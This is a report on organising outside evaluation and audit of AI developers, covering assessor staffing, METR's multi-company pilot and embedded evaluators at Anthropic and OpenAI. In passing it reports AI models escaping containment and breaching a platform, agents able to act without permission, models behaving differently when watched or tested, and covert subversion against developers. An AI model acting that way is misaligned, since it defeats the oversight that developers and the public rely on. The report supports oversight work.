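# How to organise outside evaluation and audit of AI developers: local, regional and central bodies

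## What outside assessors do, and why their number and location matter

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and a growing number of outside organisations test them too. Some of these organisations also read internal documents, question staff and judge whether the company does what it has promised. A few of the outside organisations are government institutes, many are small nonprofits, and some are commercial firms. In this report, "assessment body" means any of them.

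Few people outside the industry had heard of this work until 2026, when a series of incidents with AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) drew attention to it. In July, OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. California's governor signed two laws on AI assessors the same month, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Executives of six technology companies then signed a non-binding White House document that commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

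Demand for assessors therefore jumped within months, but the number of people who can do the work cannot grow that quickly. Much of the evidence they need is also held inside the companies. These constraints raise the questions of whether each developer should have its own assessors or several should share them, and who should employ and pay them.

### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests a model or system to find out what it can do or how it behaves. The assessor gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran such a test on OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. If a model turns out to be very capable in a field such as biology, the developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public, test it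 again, and then decide whether to release it.

An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard. Suppose a company has promised that no more than a dozen employees can copy its model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. An auditor would ask for the access logs, talk to the engineers who run the servers and report whether the promise holds, possibly without querying the model at all.

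*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" a little more broadly, so that it can also cover the organisation behind a model. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. It counts the nonprofit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level.

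Evaluation and audit may call for different people. The Redwood Research researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. For example, a tester who breaks into a company's network generates a fact about its defences. Judging whether the risk is tolerable is a separate job, which requires weighing that fact against everything else known about the company. Buck also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts in the period when the risks are greatest, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, auditors depend more than evaluators do on access to internal records and staff. Evaluators can do a good deal through the same connection that paying customers use.

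### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Most of the published evidence about AI models comes from the companies that sell them. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report that describes its behaviour and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to whoever carried them out, and found that 68% were the developers' own. Outside evaluators carried out a small share, and the same ones worked for several developers.

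Developers have good reason to test their own systems because, as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out, their internal teams know those systems and the development process deeply. The Forum wants outside assessment to complement internal testing and does not expect it to replace that work.

Internal testing has two weaknesses, which Brundage and colleagues think make each other worse. First, a developer cannot foresee every way its system might cause harm, and a close-knit team tends to stop voicing doubts. Second, the developer wants to release the system on schedule, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Before release, the British and American government institutes identified safety problems that insiders had missed, and the developers then fixed them. Outsiders can also find mistakes by repeating a developer's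 tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors in how the original team implemented a test, biased scoring, and results that shift when someone rewords the prompt slightly.

Another reason to assess models from outside the company emerged in August 2026. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave a model the same task while varying the user's apparent identity. The model tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Even so, a developer's employees may be the people least likely to see how a model treats everyone else, and an outsider who uses a company badge and login may have the same problem.

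An assessor who works with several developers can also compare their models and notice patterns that a developer who sees only its own would miss. The assessor can then introduce one developer's good safeguards to another.

Outside testing is still not fully reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to draw conclusions from a test that hold beyond its specific setting. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which affects both internal and outside testing.

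### What an assessment body needs

To do either job, a body needs specialists, time, computing power, access to models, enough security to protect a company's secrets, and the right to publish.

Audits need a wide range of specialists. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for experts in subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, and for auditors to look at incentives inside the company as well as at the technology. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, went further, telling Krywko that the audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. That requirement sets a minimum size for an audit team however little work there is, since a body that serves one small developer would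 still need most of the roles.

Assessors complain most about lack of access. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators could only send the model a prompt and read its reply, as any member of the public could. Very few could look at the model's internal workings or at company documents. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give outside groups the same access as their own safety employees. Chiodo warns that documents alone would not help much, since an auditor with a million of them gets as little done as an auditor with none, and auditors need people who can tell them where to look.

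Assessors' dependence on AI companies for computing power is easy to overlook. METR takes no funding from these companies but uses a significant amount of free model time from them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Assessors may have to travel to the developer for some evidence, because sharing it elsewhere would be a security risk. Developers reasonably worry about the theft of model weights and research secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some tests may be impossible to repeat outside the company, because it cannot safely share the infrastructure they run on.

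Outside evaluators currently have very little time. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and got four. Evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Yet according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Audits take longer still. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the scheme by Brundage and colleagues, gives a few weeks for an audit at the first assurance level, months at the second and years at the third. France's national evaluation institute has published advice on rationing time, computing power, access and expertise. As summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the advice is to settle first which decision the work will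 inform, then run light tests and go deeper only where they show a signal.

Outside assessment achieves little for anyone outside the company if the assessor has no right to publish. The letter of September 2026 asked that evaluators keep full editorial control. An assessor who has that right on paper may still hold back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want the company to let them back in. Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Buck points out that a report can base its conclusion on facts it does not state, so readers can only trust the assessor's judgement.

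### How many assessors there are

No reliable count of the whole sector exists for 2026, and the best estimate is from 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety, with the number of full-time staff at each. Its "Evals" category has three organisations: UK AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31, and Apollo Research, another nonprofit, with 19. That makes 100 people, out of about 1,100 in AI safety as a whole.

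The category is narrow, and the same list puts other bodies that test or assess AI under different headings, including Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), Palisade Research (6) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (10). Adding those four brings the total to 160, though not all of these people work full-time on assessment. The list omits SecureBio. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what they called an intuitive guess at each figure. One reader noticed that the author had always revised past years' figures upwards, and suggested that the current totals might be too low by half or more. A reasonable estimate is that between 100 and 300 people worked at specialist bodies of this kind in 2025.

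Some have grown since. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight people to about 30 during the year. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Algorithmic auditing, which covers automated decision systems of many kinds, is a larger neighbouring profession. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or close to it. Some of them could move into evaluating AI developers, but a background in algorithmic audits does not by itself equip anyone to judge whether a model could help to make a pathogen.

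The amount of work to set against these numbers is growing fast. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Even if each had only one model, five developers would need five audits and about fifteen risk evaluations a year in that state alone. Irwin concludes that too few people have the right skills to staff a regime of that strength, and that training more may take longer than its supporters realise.

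AI might do part of the work, and assessors already use it. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they found significantly worse than that of human researchers (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Models have improved quickly since then, but better models do not solve the further problem of an assessor relying on a developer's own models to investigate that developer.

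The shortage of experts also makes it harder to find independent assessors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies already. Barring everyone with such ties would further shrink a pool of a few hundred people.

### Local, regional and central bodies

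With so few people, it matters where they are based and how many developers each of them serves. A local body serves one developer or one site. It can be a separate organisation or a separate team, like the staff of the consulting firm Accenture who are to work inside Anthropic. A regional body serves several developers within a state, a country or a group of countries, alongside other regional bodies. A central body serves all the developers under an authority. Whether a body is regional or central therefore depends on which authority is being considered. For example, a single federal assessor in Washington would be central for the United States but regional in a worldwide system.

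In a mixed form, a central body employs the assessors and posts them at the developer's site. They are embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Their salary, promotion and next posting depend on the central body.

The argument for a local body is that people who work with one company's code, tools and staff every day know what is normal there and whom to ask. The same familiarity makes capture more likely, meaning that assessors drift towards the interests or outlook of the company they assess. Chiodo describes auditors who have a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

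Central bodies can compare developers with one another and share one group of specialists among all of them (pooling). But oversight then depends on one institution, and if it misses something, no other body is in a position to catch it. Brundage and colleagues prefer a field of mostly private auditors under public supervision, partly to keep power over AI oversight from concentrating in one place. The signatories of the September letter likewise want each company to admit several evaluation groups.

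### Five teams or one pool

Arithmetic can show how much pooling specialists helps. Suppose five developers each generate enough work to keep three specialists busy on average. A team of exactly three for each developer would be too small, because work arrives unevenly, with a release one week and an incident the next, and a team with no slack falls further behind over time.

The square-root staffing rule, which managers of call centres use, gives a reasonable amount of slack:

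staff = load + √load

Load here means the average number of specialists who would be at work if no job had to wait. The square root appears because, when jobs arrive independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number in progress (the typical size of its fluctuations) is the square root of its average. The rule adds one standard deviation as a reserve. Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt showed in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981) that if the reserve stays proportional to the square root of the load, the share of jobs that have to wait settles at a constant level as the system grows. With a reserve equal to the square root of the load, that share is a little over one in five.

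A team serving one developer needs 3 + √3 ≈ 4.7 people, so five separate teams need about 23.7. A single pool serving all five has a load of 15 and needs 15 + √15 ≈ 18.9. Pooling saves 4.8 people, a fifth of the total, because a busy week at one developer usually coincides with a quiet week at another. That saving equals a quarter of Apollo's estimated staff in 2025, which matters in a sector this small.

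Specialists in the pool, unlike those on separate teams, have to learn a new codebase and new internal tools, and get to know new colleagues, each time they move to another developer. If this relearning takes up a share *k* of their working time, only 1 − *k* is left for useful work, so the load on the pool rises to 15/(1 − *k*).

| Time lost to relearning (*k*) | Load on the pool | Staff needed | Saving against five teams |
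|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 18.8 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 21.4 | 26.1 | −2.4 |

Pooling breaks even when the pool also needs 23.7 people. This happens at a load of about 19.3, which 15/(1 − *k*) reaches when *k* is about 22%. The gain from pooling therefore disappears if specialists lose roughly one day in five to relearning. The example doesn't show whether the real figure is higher or lower, but the amount of relearning depends on choices that developers and assessors make. Common formats for records would reduce it. So would a resident at each site who knows whom to ask, which is one advantage of the mixed form.

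Two regional bodies, one for three of the developers and one for the other two, would need 12 and 8.4 people. The total of 20.4 would achieve two-thirds of the saving from replacing separate teams with a central pool. Regional staff would also have fewer systems to learn than central staff. If regional staff lost 5% of their time to relearning and central staff lost 15%, the two regional bodies would need 21.4 people in all and the central pool 21.8.

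These figures assume that the developers' busy periods are independent, and they probably are not. A company that sees a rival about to release a model has a reason to hurry its own. If all five peaks coincided, the pool would need the same 23.7 people as the separate teams and would save nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers' workloads, the reserve grows from √15 to √45, the pool needs 21.7 people, and the saving drops from 4.8 people to 2.0. The break-even point then falls to a *k* of about 10%. A law that required evaluations at fixed intervals could recover some of the lost saving by staggering the dates between developers, although it could hardly stagger incidents.

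The rule is also only approximate for small teams, and a figure such as 4.7 people has to be rounded to a whole number. The exact formula for a simple queue of this kind shows that about half of all jobs wait when four people handle a load of three, and about 24% wait when five do. A pool of 19 handling a load of 15 also keeps about 24% waiting. In whole people, the fair comparison is therefore 25 against 19, a saving of six. This moves the break-even point up to roughly 26%, so the 22% is best treated as a rough figure.

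Specialisation has the opposite effect to clustering and increases the saving from pooling. The example treats the three specialists as interchangeable, but a biologist cannot stand in for a network security expert. If each developer needs on average one person in each of three fields, the same rule gives 30 people for separate teams and 21.7 for three shared pools, one for each field. Pooling now saves more than eight people, and sharing helps most where skills are rare. The rule is roughest with a load of one, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

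Pooling saves a smaller share of staff as the field grows. With ten times the work, a load of 30 at each developer, separate teams need 177 people and a pool needs 162. The saving falls from a fifth to less than a tenth, and relearning of about 9% is enough to cancel it. The staffing case for one shared body is therefore strongest now, while assessors are scarce and teams are small.

### What every arrangement has to settle

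The calculation leaves out capture, secrecy and money, any of which can make an apparently efficient arrangement fail. Three questions apply to every case, in AI and in older fields of inspection.

Specialist assessors may be based inside one developer, in a body that several developers share, or in a central institution. Their location determines how many the system needs and how much each of them knows about the company they are assessing.

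Outside assessors' access ranges from typing prompts, as any member of the public can, to having a desk and a login, as a colleague would. Assessors with closer access see more but also have more to lose by offending the developer.

Money for outside assessment can come from the developer under assessment, from philanthropists, from taxes, or from a levy, which is a compulsory charge on all developers that goes into a shared fund. An assessor who would lose the next contract over a harsh report has a reason to soften it, unlike one whose salary doesn't depend on the findings.

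## One small nonprofit assessing four developers

In February and March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with about 30 staff, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the largest AI developers, in a single pilot exercise. It published one report on all four in May. This is a real instance of pooling, although with fewer developers than the five in the staffing example.

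Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started METR inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent in 2023. For its first few years it mostly tested individual models, often just before their release. In late 2025 it set out a different plan, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR was concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and the developers cannot stop them. Developers use their strongest models for their own work, so a test timed to a public release can come too late to catch this.

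### How the pilot ran

METR and the companies had no template for the negotiations. The agreements they reached gave no company the right to approve the public report, which was an advance for METR because it had previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company could leave silently at any point until it had approved the use of its non-public information.

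Each company then gave METR access to the most capable model or models it had in-house, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR also asked for information that outsiders rarely get, such as how employees used AI agents, how the company monitored those agents and how fast its research was advancing. The companies privately reported some of the incidents that METR analysed.

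METR's own testing used six benchmarks, four of which it had built, and eight open-ended tasks, including hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists these tests alongside published evidence about how AI performs in real work.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could remove or anonymise anything about themselves. After that, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

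METR's main conclusion was that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

The assessment window ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. The stages that followed took another nine weeks, and METR published the report on 19 May. The negotiations took additional time.

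METR's summary does not give the number of people who worked on the pilot, but METR's size sets an upper limit. A New York Times profile from April, reprinted in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit. If all 30 had worked only on the pilot for the 13 weeks from the start of the window to publication, each of the four companies would have received just under 100 person-weeks, or a little less than two years of one person's work. The real figure must be a good deal lower, because during the same months METR also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and a section of another Anthropic risk report, and reworked a study of how much AI speeds up programmers.

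### What a shared assessor gains and loses

METR could build tasks, software and procedures once and use them to study models from several developers. It released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, as open-source software, and the intended users include at least one government unit. The pilot also gave METR a process it could repeat. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a further risk assessment exercise for August to October 2026.

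METR believes that assessing four companies, with this depth of access, also let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. An assessor with access to only one of them would have had no basis for conclusions about the other three.

The other big gain should have been comparison between companies, but the public got little of it. METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons on capabilities or safety, so readers learn what was true of the four companies in general but not which had the weakest safeguards. The companies may have learned more from their private reports, but a legislator choosing where to intervene, or an engineer choosing where to work, cannot use a comparison that METR has not published.

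The loss of depth is harder to measure. Four weeks was enough to examine one kind of risk, and the pilot did not try to cover others, such as whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. METR got its closest look at any company's systems from a separate project, started by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. METR had no equivalent for the other three companies, so even within the pilot it knew one developer better than the rest.

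A joint report also has to wait for the slowest company. If each company independently had an 80% chance of approving its disclosures within a month, the chance that all four would finish on time would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one is late, the assessor can delay the report, drop that company or accept heavier redactions to get its approval. With separate reports, the assessor could publish three companies' results while the fourth was still negotiating its disclosures.

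Because each company has the right to leave silently, the risk of losing one adds up in the same way. If each company had a 10% chance of withdrawing, the chance of losing at least one would be about 34%. The public might not find out, because a list of four participants cannot show whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw its private report.

METR is unusually frank about how the companies' say over disclosure affected its report. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly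 relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that a company changed them, but readers cannot check this because the companies removed the evidence they would need.

Sharing an assessor also puts the secrets of several competitors in one place. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A nonprofit of this size still has to protect material that would interest anyone who wants to steal from Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, with far fewer security staff than those companies have.

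### More money than researchers

METR raised money in 2026 much faster than it added staff. On 14 August it announced in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC, which cited METR's latest US tax filing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since donors may pay their commitments over several years. A better comparison is with the amount METR was seeking in November 2025, which was about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. The commitments were nearly five times that total of about $15 million.

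METR gets its money mainly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and also names the British government's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money. METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays the interview. By October it still had fewer than 50 employees. The $71 million would pay 50 people the highest advertised salary for almost three years, excluding benefits, computing and other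 costs.

METR cannot easily solve this by paying more. It says its base salaries are already competitive with those of top AI labs, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, which covers the start of the pilot, says METR was "investing heavily in hiring". By June it had recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, moved some contractors into full-time jobs and hired a chief operating officer. METR can also recruit from the developers themselves. Tom Cunningham, an economist, joined from OpenAI in 2025 and later worked on the pilot. Such recruits know how a developer works, but they also have ties that an outside assessor is not supposed to have.

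Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, almost quadrupled its staff in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Much of its work probably needs neither secret information nor an AI developer's trust, which would make it easier to expand than METR's kind of assessment.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched only in January 2026, under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. It works on the methods and standards that auditors would need and has run a pilot with Google on giving evaluators secure access.

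Lack of money may still hold back bodies less well known than METR. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model, and asked whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. METR's donors protect it from that danger, but other assessors may not be able to raise $71 million.

### Common rules for separate bodies

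If small bodies merged, they could share lawyers, security staff and contracts. But they would lose some of the variety in their expertise and funding, and developers would face a single assessor with no legal authority over them. The AI Evaluator Forum aims to get some of the benefits of a merger while its members stay separate. Transluce, the nonprofit lab that studied how models treat different users, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum had twelve member organisations in November 2026.

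Its main product is AEF-1, a standard with a checklist covering an evaluator's independence, its access and what it makes public. It released AEF-1 in December 2025 with help from METR staff. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The evaluator fills in the checklist for each assessment so readers can see the terms it worked under. METR did this for the pilot, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted the standard.

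Common rules can strengthen a small body's position in negotiations. When every credible evaluator asks for the same minimum terms, a developer gains less by looking for a more compliant one, and each evaluator can spend less time negotiating contracts.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than the terms of METR's pilot. It would allow only time-limited redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The Forum also organised the September 2026 letter that asked for employee-level access.

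AEF-1 has weaknesses that matter for a shared assessor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not past jobs or pending offers. The checklist for METR's pilot therefore omits Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI, one of the four companies. In a later METR assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the second case itself, which was more than the question required. The standard also has a general clause on disclosing conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would read broadly.

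AEF-1 could probably fix this easily by treating competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, as the scientific journal *PNAS* does. This would only require disclosure, so it would not shrink the pool of people who can do the work.

Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 rules out control by the developer under assessment but does not expressly rule out control by a competitor. This is less of a problem in a joint exercise, because each of the four companies was itself under assessment, so the rule covers all four. It is still a problem when an evaluator assesses one company and a rival of that company holds a stake in the evaluator.

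Twelve separate bodies may also be less independent of one another than they appear. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlapping staff, boards and funders. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser at Transluce. This overlap makes it easier to agree on common rules, but when two members reach the same conclusion, the second opinion adds less than it would from an unconnected body.

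### Whether access is the real bottleneck

One objection to the concern about staffing is that assessors lack access, so more researchers would not help. METR's record partly supports this objection. METR lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download. A larger METR could test more models of that kind, but it could not examine an unreleased OpenAI model without OpenAI's consent.

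Once a developer has agreed to an assessment, it also sets the terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies control the terms both of assessments they opt into and of those they pay for. Outsiders who go ahead without permission may lose access or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A reader of METR's summary of the pilot wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Twenty more researchers would not have changed that. AEF-1 does not change it either, because, as Bak-Coleman observes, the standard offers no remedy when a company declines to invite an evaluator back.

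But as access improved in 2026, the shortage of people became more obvious. For the pilot, four developers gave METR more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had involved, and METR covered one kind of risk in a four-week window. By October, Anthropic was discussing closer access with METR and other nonprofits, but METR still employed fewer than 50 people. METR advertised salaries of half a million dollars, which suggests that access was not the only constraint.

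Better access also creates work. An evaluator that can only send prompts needs staff to design them and analyse the answers. If it can also see internal records, it needs people to read them, question employees, protect the material and negotiate over what to publish. Access mostly limits what an assessment can establish, while staff numbers limit how many companies an assessor can cover and how often. A developer can grant more access in a day, but training a researcher takes years.

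Technology may make access easier to grant. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind employees as saying that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts in AVERI's pilot. An evaluator that can keep its tests secret has less need to trust the developer, though someone still has to write the tests and interpret the results.

Law can remove part of the access problem. An Illinois statute that the governor signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit by not inviting anyone, and the work will need far more qualified auditors than METR has managed to hire.

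## Assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In its pilot with four companies, METR tested their models, asked for information, and left when the pilot ended. In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company laptops and logins. A month later, OpenAI agreed to admit staff from four outside bodies. These are the closest arrangements now in use between assessors and AI developers.

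### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes its passage on outside assessors. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would do both audit and evaluation, checking whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the training process as well as finished models. He said Anthropic would do this even if no other company did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access the same day.

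Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could honour that pledge without giving any assessor a desk, a login or permission to question staff, so the accord asks for much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI cited the accord to justify its own programme.

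### METR's six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the METR team on 15 October. Its six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carrying a Reuters report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the networks).

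METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. The company can require redactions, but only in narrow categories it set in advance. METR can object publicly to cuts it thinks are excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms came out of a negotiation. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

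Other assessors get less. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
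- The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. In October METR was the only body there.

Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but SecureBio could lose that opportunity if Anthropic dislikes the review. Anthropic must also approve the review before anyone outside reads it.

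### What an assessor who serves rivals may not see

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture for fear of leaks, partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. Some assessments probably will need them. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would catch less, and an assessor who didn't know about the design could overrate the monitor.

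Each developer has a reason to show less to a body that also serves its rivals, a drawback of pooling that the staffing calculation did not include. An assessor who promised never to work for a competitor could reasonably ask to see the architecture too, but would be at greater risk of capture by the developer.

Anthropic and METR have addressed the problem by separating the team from the rest of METR. Binding agreements cover its members, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, so if all six team members are technical, more than a fifth of METR's technical staff are now assigned to one developer. Their colleagues cannot simply step in when the team is busy, and until METR publishes what the team has noticed at Anthropic, its members cannot share it with a colleague who is studying OpenAI.

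In practice the six are a local team within a larger body, METR, which still employs them. But most of the benefit of comparing companies has to wait until material is published, after redaction.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were accompanied on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose that it had done so.

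On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a separate agreement with OpenAI, with different tasks and terms.

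Apollo is sending six people for four months, the largest team among those whose size is public. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will test about subversion, which is when a model covertly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see training data, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and records of flagged behaviour. It plans to publish two reports.

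METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

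Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will have access to a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, should follow in early 2027.

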